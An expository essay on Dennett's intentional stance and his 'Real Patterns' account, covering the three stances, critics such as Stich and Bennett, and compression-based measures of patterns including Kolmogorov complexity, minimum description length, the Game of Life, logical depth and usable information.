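# The intentional stance and real patterns: when beliefs and goals are the cheapest way to predict a system

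## Three ways to predict what a system will do

The intentional stance is a strategy for predicting behaviour. An observer treats a person, animal or machine as a rational agent, works out what it believes and wants, and expects it to do whatever would serve those wants. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and spent the next two decades defending it. He borrowed the technical term "intentional" from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. It covers every mental state that is about something, such as a belief about the weather or a plan to go out.

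People use the intentional stance on each other all day, which is uncontroversial. Dennett's controversial claim is that a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them. Comparing the intentional stance with his two alternatives, the physical stance and the design stance, helps clarify the claim.

### One chess move, predicted three times

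Dennett often uses a chess computer as an example. Suppose the human player has left a knight where the computer can capture it, but the computer would lose a rook a few moves later if it did. We want to predict whether it will take the knight.

From the physical stance, an observer predicts the machine's reply from its physical state and the laws of physics. That means tracing the energy of the player's keystroke through every circuit until the machine prints its move. Dennett had no doubt that this would work in principle, but he thought it pointless.

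An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the machine works as its makers designed it to, and ignores what it is made of. With a copy of the program, the observer can predict the move by following the instructions by hand. The smallest parts the observer considers can be transistors and switches, multipliers and dividers, or whole modules that generate strategies and test their consequences. At each level, the observer assumes that every part works as designed. If a transistor has burnt out, the prediction may fail, and the observer could have foreseen this only by taking the physical stance.

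The intentional stance adds the further assumption that the program is good at chess. The observer asks what the best reply would be for a player who wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board. The observer reasons that the computer wants to keep its rook and can see that taking the knight would lose it, so it will leave the knight alone. This prediction doesn't require considering the computer's circuits or code. According to Dennett, the best chess programs were already too complex by 1971 for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was the only usable method for a human opponent.

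The observer still has to supply the machine's goals and their relative weights, its constraints, and its information, including any misinformation. Dennett says his own forecast might depend on whether the computer has information that he can't see four moves ahead. A forecast will be poor if the observer gets these things wrong, if several moves are about equally good, or if the observer plays worse chess than the machine. It will also fail wherever the program has a blind spot, which an observer using only the intentional stance can't see in advance.

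Each step from physical to design to intentional prediction saves work but adds a way of being wrong. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett ranks physical predictions as the most accurate, followed by design predictions and then intentional ones. But the more accurate methods usually require an impractical amount of computation, and they lose what he calls portability. A wiring diagram helps predict one model of computer, whereas asking "what is the best move here?" helps predict any competent player, whatever it is made of.

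The intentional stance more often produces a shortlist of likely actions than a single prediction. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, says that a typical chess position offers very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them. Ten years later he wrote that the stance can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves. These are rough estimates from someone who knew the game, not measurements. Similarly, we can't use the stance to predict a stock trader's exact purchases, but we may be able to predict with confidence that she will not buy utilities today.

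These coarse predictions are useful because they can be chained. Dennett imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. We can predict that the President will confer with the cabinet, the cabinet will support removing the Secretary, reporters will write about it, editors will comment, and readers will send letters to the editors. These are safe predictions, but we could not make them with any practicable extension of physics or biology.

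### The recipe and its assumption of rationality

*True Believers*, which Dennett reprinted in his book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), sets the procedure out in order:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its desires in the light of its beliefs.

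The prediction depends on working out which beliefs and desires the system ought to have. Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to assume that the system believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. This credits the system with slightly too much, since everyone forgets things. A false belief needs a special history, which usually involves true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because Jones said it and because he rightly believes that Jones is clever and doesn't mean to deceive him. For desires, the observer starts with a basic list (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain) and adds whatever the system believes to be a means to these. Language allows far more specific desires, such as wanting a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy, which nobody would attribute to a creature that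 could not speak.

For example, a mouse might see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. The observer credits it with the two matching beliefs, a desire for the cheese and a desire to avoid the cat, and predicts that it will go right. Dennett points out that this prediction also assumes the mouse can infer from "there is a cat on the left" and "if there is a cat on the left, I had better not go left" that it had better not go left. An attribution is a specific set of beliefs and goals credited to a system, and the observer can't predict behavior from one without assuming that the system is rational enough to draw such inferences. Otherwise, a mouse with all of these beliefs might still walk up to the cat.

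Inferring the mouse's beliefs and desires from its behaviour is circular. Going right is evidence that it believes the cheese is there only if it wants cheese, and evidence that it wants cheese only if it believes the cheese is there. Dennett admits this, but says that the demonstrable needs of survival, regularities in behaviour, and a trust that natural selection has designed the animal well constrain the inference.

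Stephen Stich thought that the assumption of rationality misdescribes how people predict one another. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, people first look for a missing piece of information or an unexpected goal, and only later doubt the person's rationality. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands back the wrong change. Customers conclude that he is not yet good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat them out of two cents. Stich also rejects the appeal to evolution, because natural selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive, and these need not be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every food resembling the one that made it ill will have many false beliefs but may do very well.

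Stich seems right about the lemonade stand. Dennett's method can handle the case, since it tells the observer to begin by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as the evidence requires, but the revisions make prediction more laborious. They also draw on the kind of knowledge the design stance uses, since "He is bad at mental arithmetic" is already a small piece of knowledge about how the boy works. Dennett conceded in 1971 that as such exceptions accumulate, intentional prediction becomes more cumbersome, until the observer has in effect dropped the assumption of rationality and moved to the design stance. How much work intentional prediction takes therefore depends on how nearly rational the system is.

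### Thermostats, lecterns and horoscopes

On Dennett's account, even a thermostat counts as an intentional system, though of the most degenerate sort. He is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. As he describes it, the thermostat turns the boiler off when it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature.

Dennett adds that even this is generous, because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other sensors and switches. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until its internal states can hardly be about anything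 except the warmth of the room it heats. Dennett finds no point in this series of improvements at which real belief begins.

Dennett doesn't count things like the lectern in his lecture hall as having beliefs, because attributing beliefs and desires to them adds no predictive power. We could suppose that the lectern is rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This would correctly predict that it stays put, but we already knew it wouldn't move, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

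By that standard the thermostat looks doubtful too, since an engineer who understands the device gains nothing by giving it beliefs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition, which allows talk of beliefs and desires only where it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, one stimulus and one movement cover all the facts, and beliefs add nothing. But if an animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different cues, the episodes share no single stimulus or movement. What unites them is that each tends to bring the animal food. The thermostat fails Bennett's condition. Bennett agrees that the justification for attributing beliefs comes in degrees,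 but adds that some things can still have too little of it to qualify. Dennett could accept the rule with little change to his view, except that thermostats would no longer count as having beliefs.

Dennett's own claim had grown stronger. In 1971 he said only that ascribing beliefs to the chess computer predicts its moves. He added that the beliefs could just as well be called "Intentional whatnots", because the calculation would be the same. In 1981 he held that any system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, an observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

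Dennett uses astrology to show that a popular strategy for predicting people need not be a successful one. Astrologers apply rules to a person's date and hour of birth to produce a forecast. If this worked on some people, we could call them "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there are none. Astrological predictions come true by luck, or because they are vague enough to fit nearly any outcome. Dennett pointed out in 1991 that nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns astrologers see, though some people have by selling them. By contrast, someone who bets on what people will do, using ordinary judgements about what they want and believe, can expect to beat chance.

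The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder challenge. Suppose Martians were such good physicists that they could predict every human movement particle by particle. They would not need the intentional stance to predict people, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat, and humans would then seem to be believers only to observers as limited as humans are. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials to order 500 shares of General Motors, but would miss a real pattern in the world if they did not also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. This reply works only for someone who already accepts that such a pattern exists in the world, independently of the observer.

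### Are beliefs real?

Dennett took up this problem in *Real Patterns*. By then philosophers called the everyday practice of interpreting people as believing, wanting and intending things "folk psychology". Anyone can use it to predict that a person will duck when a brick comes flying. Most philosophers thought there were only two options. Either beliefs exist, or they are figments of a bad theory, as eliminative materialism holds. Dennett wanted to show that a position in between was respectable.

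Dennett had tried to do this before with an analogy. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody can find by cutting an object open, but it helps predict correctly when the object will tip over. He suggested that beliefs are abstract objects of much the same sort. Two critics objected to the comparison in 1988, for opposite reasons. Peter Smith argued that centres of gravity are useful fictions, because it is strictly false that the attraction between the Earth and the Moon involves two point masses, whereas Dennett wanted the pattern in an agent's actions to be real. Fred Dretske argued that centres of gravity are real, since the resultant force does act through a point.

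Dennett hoped that the two complaints cancelled out, but conceded that he had more explaining to do. He first set aside the question of whether abstract objects exist at all, because it applies equally to all of them. He defined one of his own, "Dennett's lost sock center", as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. It is as abstract as a centre of gravity, but useless. He was interested in why some abstract objects deserve a place in science, and whether beliefs are among them.

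He sorts the available answers into five, running from the most realist to the least:

- Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are things in the head, formulas in a "language of thought" that the brain uses, and that folk psychology succeeds because it dimly makes out this inner structure.
- Donald Davidson holds that beliefs are real though no one way of reporting them is uniquely correct, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius report the same temperature (a comparison that Dennett thinks too comfortable).
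- Dennett calls his own view mild realism: beliefs are real because there is a real pattern in behaviour, one that permits a shorter description than listing every detail.
- Richard Rorty holds that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders.
- Paul Churchland holds that there are no beliefs, and expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will give up folk psychology for it.

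These are Dennett's summaries of his rivals, and he says that all five accept that folk psychology predicts people very reliably. That doesn't fit Rorty well, since Dennett also says Rorty suspects that the players of the game talk each other into its success. Dennett uses the comparison with astrology to answer that suspicion. In reply to Churchland, he makes the same point about effort that the chess computer illustrated. A neuron-level description of people would certainly make fewer errors, but using it might take so much effort that hardly anyone would switch.

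## Measuring a pattern by how far it shortens a description

Dennett uses pictures that have nothing to do with minds to explain what he means by a real pattern. He wrote a program that prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row. This makes a strip with five black squares, a pattern he calls "bar code". The program then adds noise by switching the color of some dots at random. He printed six of these strips, which he calls frames and labels A to F.

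The frames differ in how much noise they contain. The reprint in Bedau and Humphreys's *Emergence* (2008) gives noise ratios of 1% for D, 10% for B, 25% for A and C, 33% for E and 50% for F. Brons's *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs* (2019), which redraws the frames from Dennett's recipe, gives the same range. The squares are almost perfect in D. In F every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and Dennett says readers will have to take his word that the same program made it.

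Dennett tests whether bar code is really there in each frame by counting the bits needed to send the frame to someone else. The bit map lists every dot, so it always takes 900 bits. According to Dennett, a pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever comes up with that description. If someone rewrote frame B in hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, hardly anyone would notice anything regular in it, but the same short description would still be available.

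### What the exceptions cost

Dennett suggests describing frame D as bar code "with the following exceptions", followed by the numbers of the wrong dots. Identifying one of the 900 dots takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. Frame D has about nine exceptions, so the list takes about 88 bits. Frame B has about ninety, so the list takes about 883 bits, which leaves only 17 bits for describing bar code itself before the description is as long as the 900-bit bit map. At 25% noise, the list is more than twice as long as the bit map.

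At 9.8 bits per exception, this kind of description would be nearly five times as long as the bit map for frame F, though Dennett expected it to be only trivially longer. It would also be longer than the bit map for frames A, C and E, where he thinks the squares are easy to see. His criterion still holds, because it requires only that some description be shorter than the bit map, and a more efficient code exists.

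The efficient code goes through the dots in order and records whether each one fits bar code. It saves space by using short codes for common outcomes and long codes for rare ones. The ideal length for an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p bits. At 10% noise, a dot that fits costs about 0.15 bits and an exception costs about 3.3. (A code can achieve fractions of a bit by handling many dots together.) Frame B then needs 810 × 0.15 bits for the dots that fit and 90 × 3.3 for the exceptions, which comes to about 422 bits before rounding. In general the cost is 900 × H(p), where p is the noise ratio and H is the binary entropy:

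H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Frame | Noise | Expected exceptions | List of exceptions | Efficient code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 1% | 9 | 88 bits | 73 bits |
| B | 10% | 90 | 883 bits | 422 bits |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,208 bits | 730 bits |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,915 bits | 823 bits |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,416 bits | 900 bits |

Both columns leave out the bits needed to state the bar code pattern and the noise ratio. If these take 60 bits, for example, the description of frame F comes to 960 bits, which is the slight excess over the bit map that Dennett had in mind. Frame E comes to 883 bits, only slightly shorter than the bit map. If stating the pattern and noise ratio took more than 77 bits, E's description would also be longer than the bit map.

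The reality of the pattern in E need not depend on so small a margin, because Dennett thinks of a frame as a window on a much larger body of data. In a strip ten times as long with the same noise, bar code would save about 766 bits and take no more bits to state than before. A faint pattern can need a lot of data before it saves more bits than it takes to state.

Frame F raises a different difficulty because we know its maker started from bar code. Brons argues that this history should not count, because in the cases the frames stand for, such as a person's behaviour, nobody starts with a clean pattern and adds noise. We start with noisy data and ask whether the pattern describes them. Dennett thinks there is something self-contradictory about an "indiscernible pattern".

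### Why prediction and compression are the same task

An outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record, so an observer who predicts well, giving high probabilities to the things that happen, can record them in few bits. Any efficient code also implies a set of probabilities, since a code of n bits suits an outcome with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Dennett's essay, treats finding a pattern as equivalent to finding regularities that support prediction. A horoscope vague enough to fit any outcome saves no bits, because it makes no outcome more probable than another.

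The number of bits saved in recording a chess move measures how much the intentional stance helps to predict it. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves. An observer who knows nothing about chess strategy gives each the same probability, so recording the move takes log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits. Dennett estimated that the intentional stance rules out nine in ten legal moves. If that is right and the three left are equally likely, recording the move takes log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, which saves 3.3 bits.

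That figure assumes the player never makes a move outside the shortlist. If the observer gave the other 27 moves no chance, a single blunder would take infinitely many bits to record. A more careful observer might put 90% of the probability on the three good moves and spread the other 10% over the rest. If those odds are right, recording a move takes about 2.4 bits on average, and the saving falls to 2.5 bits.

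The observer also needs to know the rules of chess and how to tell a good move from a bad one. If stating this took 10,000 bits, the intentional stance would shorten the total description only after about 4,000 moves. The same knowledge would also help describe the moves of every other competent player, which is the portability Dennett values. People who already know chess don't need this knowledge spelled out. Dennett cites the finding that experts can take in a position from a real game at a glance and recall it accurately, but do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random, while novices find both equally hard.

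### The shortest program

Dennett's criterion mentions "some description", and mathematicians can define precisely how short a description can be. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K(S), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, compare a million tosses of a fair coin with a string that repeats "01" half a million times. A very short program prints the second string, but no program for the first is substantially shorter than a list of every toss. Gregory Chaitin, a founder of this branch of mathematics, defined a random string as one that no program can shorten in this way, and Dennett took his account of patterns from that definition.

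Most strings are random in this sense. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames of 900 dots, but fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 890 bits. So fewer than one frame in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten bits.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, we could write a second program that goes through all strings in order, uses the first program to measure each, and prints the first string whose complexity is over a million bits. The second program needs to contain only the first program, a short loop and the number one million, so it might be a few thousand bits long. Yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. (If the first program were very long, a larger number would do.) Trying every short program doesn't work either, because some run forever and no general method can identify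 all of those in advance.

So we can show that data contain a pattern by finding a short description, but failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. For example, Dennett's computer produced the noise in frame F with a pseudo-random number generator, and he points out in a footnote that a few bits are enough to describe such a generator and reproduce its whole output. A program containing the bar-code rule, the generator and its starting value would print frame F exactly, and could well be shorter than 900 bits. If so, F would contain a real pattern under a literal reading of Dennett's criterion, though nobody could find it by looking. Brons used true random numbers for his version of F, which almost certainly has no short description.

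### What researchers measure instead

In practice, researchers replace Kolmogorov complexity with a quantity they can calculate. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, sets it out as the sum of two lengths:

total description length = L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state a model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to state the data given that model. For the frames, M is the bar code pattern together with the noise ratio, and L(D|M) is in the last column of the table. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest L(M) + L(D|M). A more elaborate model must therefore save more bits on the data than it adds to L(M).

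Suñé and Martínez explain a result from algorithmic statistics about descriptions with two parts. The first part specifies a set that contains the data as a typical member, and the second gives the data's position in that set. For frame A, the set could be all frames that differ from bar code in exactly 225 dots, and giving the position takes about 725 bits. With the best choice of set, the two parts together are as short as the shortest program, apart from a constant.

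Gładziejewski illustrates the principle with the string 0110111001101110. He considers three models, and to keep things simple he charges one bit for each wrong digit:

- Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12.
- Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10.
- Writing out the whole string takes 16 bits and gets nothing wrong, for a total of 16.

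The second model gives the shortest description of those he lists. But the string is "01101110" written twice, so a model that he doesn't list would need 8 bits and make no errors. The principle can only rank the models that someone has thought of. The ranking also depends on how many bits each error adds. Identifying which of 16 digits is wrong takes 4 bits, and if each error added that many, the second model's description would be as long as the string itself.

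Ordinary compression software gives another rough measure, since the shortest description of the data can be no longer than the compressed file. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse with six increasingly noisy images, each 65 KB before compression. The compressed files were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB. As with Dennett's frames, the saving shrinks as noise increases, and the noisiest image doesn't compress at all.

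### Names and programming languages

Dennett requires a system of description to be general, which is his reply to the objection that a name looks like an extremely short description. If the sender and receiver agree to call the frames A to F, the sender can transmit the last one by sending just "F". But a system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame would need names up to 900 bits long, so it would do no better than the bit map.

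The two-part measure leads to the same answer. Choosing among six names takes less than 3 bits, but the receiver also needs a codebook containing all six pictures. As bit maps, the pictures take 5,400 bits, which count towards L(M). Someone who explains each thing a person does by inventing a new desire for it is in effect writing a codebook, so the attributed desires fit the behaviour perfectly but don't shorten its description.

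A harder objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a one-letter command prints frame F, which would give F a very short program. Any data could be made to count as patterned this way. Suñé and Martínez mention this worry in a footnote and accept the reply that Steve Petersen takes from a standard textbook, which is to measure programs on a sufficiently small general-purpose computer. This rule excludes a computer with frame F built in, because it is bigger than it needs to be.

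A program written in one general-purpose language can run in another if we put a translator in front of it, so the two languages' measures of complexity never differ by more than the length of a translator. That length doesn't grow with the data, so the choice of language hardly matters for large bodies of data. It matters a great deal for a frame of 900 dots, because a translator could easily be longer than the whole frame. The totals for the frames are therefore meaningful only if everyone agrees on a reasonable way of stating bar code. The objection should be much less serious for beliefs, because even a few years of one person's behaviour would make an enormous record.

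### Compression and the predictive mind

Gładziejewski uses description length to explain how people come to see the patterns they do. If a code is optimal, the length of a description is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the total description length becomes

L(M) + L(D|M) ≈ −log P(M) − log P(D|M)

Here P(M) is how probable the model was before the data came in, and P(D|M) is how probable the model makes the data. Bayes' rule multiplies these two probabilities to find how much support a model has once the data are in. The model with the most support therefore also gives the shortest description.

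He then turns to predictive processing, a theory of the brain that Dennett came to endorse. The theory holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its internal model to reduce the prediction error. It does this by minimising variational free energy, which has two parts. One measures how far the brain's new estimate departs from its earlier expectations, and the other measures how badly the estimate fits the input. Gładziejewski treats these as counterparts of L(M) and L(D|M). On his view, tigers, doors and other people's beliefs are all patterns that the brain has extracted by compressing sensory data.

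Gładziejewski acknowledges that nobody knows whether the brain uses optimal codes, and that some researchers regard the mathematics as a useful model rather than a description of what neurons do. His account also implies something that Dennett did not conclude, which is that a brain in a vat receiving the same signals as yours would extract the same patterns, including a door that it could open. Gładziejewski accepts this, and concludes that we can learn from the patterns how what appears to us is structured, but not what produces it. If he is right, showing that beliefs compress a record of behaviour would likewise not establish what kind of mechanism produced the behaviour.

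### Two bettors and the same dots

So far every description has had to reproduce the data exactly, but people often want less than that. Dennett distinguishes three ways of describing frame A: bar code with every exception listed, "bar code with 25% noise", or just "bar code", ignoring the noise. The last two are lossy, meaning that nobody could recover the original frame from them. On the second description, frames A and C show the same pattern, although they differ in many individual dots.

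Lossy descriptions can be very short. Shalizi remarks in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* that randomness is easy to compress if we only need to reproduce a kind of signal instead of one particular signal. For example, he says we can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. For frame A, dropping the positions of the exceptions saves about 730 bits and leaves only the short statement of the pattern and its noise ratio. Predictions about people are lossy in the same way. We predict that the stockbroker will place the order, but not which finger movements she will use to do it.

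If a description can leave out some of the detail, two observers may reasonably keep different parts of it. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series like frame E. Jones bets on plain bar code and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and he uses a more complicated pattern that is wrong only 5% of the time. Both do better than chance, so both get rich. Brown says his pattern is more real and Jones has found a mere appearance. Jones answers that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

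Description length gives a ranking of Jones's and Brown's patterns, although Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong. Over 900 dots, Jones's errors take 823 bits to encode and Brown's take about 258. Brown's total description is therefore shorter as long as his extra rule takes fewer than 565 bits to state. Jones's pattern would still be real, because given enough data his description is also shorter than the bit map.

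The number of bits a pattern saves also determines how fast a bettor can make money from it. If a bookmaker offers even odds on every dot, a bettor who stakes the share of his money that makes it grow fastest will, in the long run, double it once for every bit his pattern saves. Jones saves 0.085 bits a dot, so he doubles his money about every twelve dots, while Brown saves 0.71 and doubles his in fewer than two. Jones would have to place more than eight times as many bets to keep up with Brown.

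Scientists often find several patterns in one set of data in this way. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, gives the example of sea height. The surface is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. They attribute its broad hills and valleys to variations in gravity; the sea around Iceland, for example, is some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Tides, currents and winds cause smaller differences. The simplest pattern leaves the largest errors, and the more complicated ones follow the measurements more closely. Oceanographers learn about a different cause from each pattern, so a better fit is no reason to discard the others. McAllister also argues that compression can't separate real patterns from bogus ones, since how well a pattern compresses the data depends on how much noise accompanies it.

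Jones's pattern is also easier to use. Brown has to work hard to calculate each prediction, while Jones can make his at a glance and move on to the next bet, so Jones may end up just as rich or richer. Description length doesn't measure this work. Ladyman points out in *Patterns All The Way Up* that a high-level description can reduce the amount of processing as well as data.

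## Saving computation as well as description

A toy universe called the Game of Life separates these two kinds of saving, because a short description can fix its whole history while working that history out takes an enormous amount of calculation. The mathematician John Horton Conway devised it, and Dennett thought every philosophy student should know it well. Despite its name, it has no players. It consists of a flat grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. Time advances in ticks, and at every tick each cell counts how many of its eight neighbours are on:

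- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick, whatever it was before.
- Otherwise, the cell is off at the next tick.

Once someone has chosen which cells are on at the start, this rule settles everything that follows.

### From cells to a chess player

An observer who applies the rule cell by cell is taking the physical stance, and in this universe the predictions are perfect because there is no noise and nothing is hidden. Four cells in a square never change, and a row of three alternates between horizontal and vertical forever. A glider is a group of five cells that changes shape for four ticks and then reappears one cell further along the diagonal. An arrangement called an eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself.

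Dennett compares talk of gliders and eaters to the design stance. Nothing moves at the level of cells, which stay in place and only switch on or off. A glider does move, though Ladyman notes that after a few ticks it contains none of the cells it started with. Dennett lets the reader decide whether this motion is real.

Suppose we want to know where a lone glider will be after four million ticks. Applying the rule to just a five-by-five window around it would take 100 million cell updates. Someone who knows that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four ticks can divide four million by four and predict that it will be a million cells along the diagonal. The prediction is slightly risky, because stray debris can break a glider. Generalisations about gliders therefore need a qualifier such as "usually" or "provided nothing gets in the way", while the rule for cells has no exceptions.

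Gliders and eaters can also be parts of larger machines. Mathematicians have proved that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, is possible in Life. The writer William Poundstone calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing one would take about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a hazy glow.

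Such a machine could run a chess program, so Dennett imagines it playing chess against itself. An observer who knows what the machine is can follow its symbols and internal states instead of tracking gliders, which is still the design stance. Taking the intentional stance and working out White's best move is much quicker. The observer can then use a key that matches groups of cells to chess symbols to predict which stream of gliders will appear next. This prediction fails if the program plays badly or debris breaks the machine. Working cell by cell would mean calculating the state of several trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks.

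### What the higher levels save

A bit map of the whole game would take 10¹⁸ bits for 10¹³ cells over just 100,000 ticks. But the physical stance also provides a far shorter description. The rule takes at most 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's own state and the number of its neighbours that are on. The starting arrangement takes at most 10¹³ bits. Together they determine the entire history exactly, in about a hundred-thousandth of the length of the bit map.

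This is awkward for an account that measures patterns by the length of descriptions. The rule and the starting arrangement already determine every glider and every chess move, so mentioning gliders or chess barely shortens the description of the history any further. Naming the standard parts would shorten the description of the starting arrangement, because the machine contains many copies of them, but we can't work out which cells are on from the fact that the machine is trying to win.

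The intentional stance leaves out nearly all the detail, since we want to know White's next move and not the state of ten trillion cells. It also avoids most of the calculation. An observer who had only the rule would have to update every cell at every tick to find that move, and could discard the unwanted detail only at the end.

Dennett thinks the saving is just as great in our own world. To predict from physics that someone will duck a flying brick, we would have to trace the photons from the brick to the eye and the neurotransmitters from the optic nerve to the motor nerves.

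Ladyman warns that Life is a misleading model of science because it has a known bottom level that fixes everything else, and the only evidence for a glider is the cells themselves. Temperature, by contrast, shows up in many settings, so scientists can check one kind of evidence for it against another. But knowing Life's bottom level lets us distinguish savings in description from savings in computation. In most sciences nobody knows the complete rule, and a high-level theory may save both at once.

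### Adding time to the measure

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure, Kt, that includes it. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it as

Kt(x) = min (|M| + ⌈log₂ t⌉)

where |M| is the length in bits of a program that outputs x, t is the number of steps it takes, and the minimum covers all such programs. The logarithm makes sense if we think of someone searching for the program by guesswork. Finding a program of n bits takes about 2ⁿ guesses, and running each guess for t steps brings the total to 2ⁿ × t steps, the logarithm of which is n + log₂ t.

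This measure, however, gives computation very little weight. Running the chess machine cell by cell takes about 10¹⁸ steps, which adds only 60 bits, about as many as seven or eight characters of text. Adding the number of steps instead of its logarithm would give computation too much weight, because 10¹⁸ would far exceed any difference in description length.

The physicist Charles Bennett (not Jonathan Bennett, who proposed the unity condition) distinguished a program's running time from its length. The logical depth of a string is roughly the time its shortest program takes to produce it. A slightly longer program might be much faster, so the full definition, given in Wikipedia's *Logical depth*, uses the running time of the fastest program whose length is within a chosen number of bits of the shortest. As Complexity Explorer explains, random strings and trivial ones are both shallow. The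 shortest program for a random string contains the string and prints it, and "01" repeated half a million times is also quick to print.

A Life board that has run for a long time may be deep, because computing it from its short description takes so long. Depth therefore identifies data for which a shortcut would be valuable, but it doesn't show whether gliders, beliefs or anything else would provide one. Ladyman and Don Ross later used depth in their own criterion for real patterns.

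### Observers with limited computing power

A more direct approach is to specify what the observer can compute. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of the predictors that an observer is able to use. They write H_V(Y) for the average number of bits that the best of these predictors needs to record an outcome Y, and H_V(Y|X) for the average number it needs after seeing some data X. The usable information that X gives about Y is the difference:

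I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this measure is the same as Claude Shannon's standard measure of information. For a limited observer it can be much lower. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so by Shannon's measure it contains as much information as the original text. A human reader can get almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create information in Shannon's sense.

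Dennett makes the same comparison when he likens someone watching the Life screen to a cryptographer with new cipher text. The screen contains all the information needed to predict White's next move, but almost none of it is usable until someone translates the cells into a chess position. A chess player can then shortlist the good moves, which is worth 3.3 bits a move by the earlier estimate.

Usable information is an average over many cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single cases, which can be negative when the predictor would have been more accurate without the data. For example, suppose an observer sees a grandmaster offer a piece and confidently concludes that she wants to lose. The observer would predict her next move worse than someone who hadn't been watching.

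Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply a time limit to the two-part description length. They consider only probabilistic models P that run within T steps, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The length of the chosen program, |P|, is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with this much computing power can find. The other part of the description length is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how random the data look to that observer.

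This largely resolves the difficulty with frame F, whose noise came from a short pseudo-random number generator. Under Levin's measure, the output of such a generator is still simple, because the generator is short and runs quickly. But Finzi and colleagues consider observers whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. They prove that, for any such observer, the output of a generator strong enough for cryptography has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. Cryptographers assume that such generators exist, though nobody has proved it. The one in Dennett's computer was probably too weak for the proof to apply.

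Finzi and colleagues also argue that an observer with limited computing power needs a longer program to predict Life than an unlimited observer does. With enough computing power, an observer can apply the short rule over and over, but a limited observer has to learn the different kinds of object, such as gliders, along with their speeds and what happens when they collide. This description takes more bits to state than the rule, but each prediction then takes much less computation. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that Life meets their formal definition of this kind of emergence, but they tested the idea on simpler systems.

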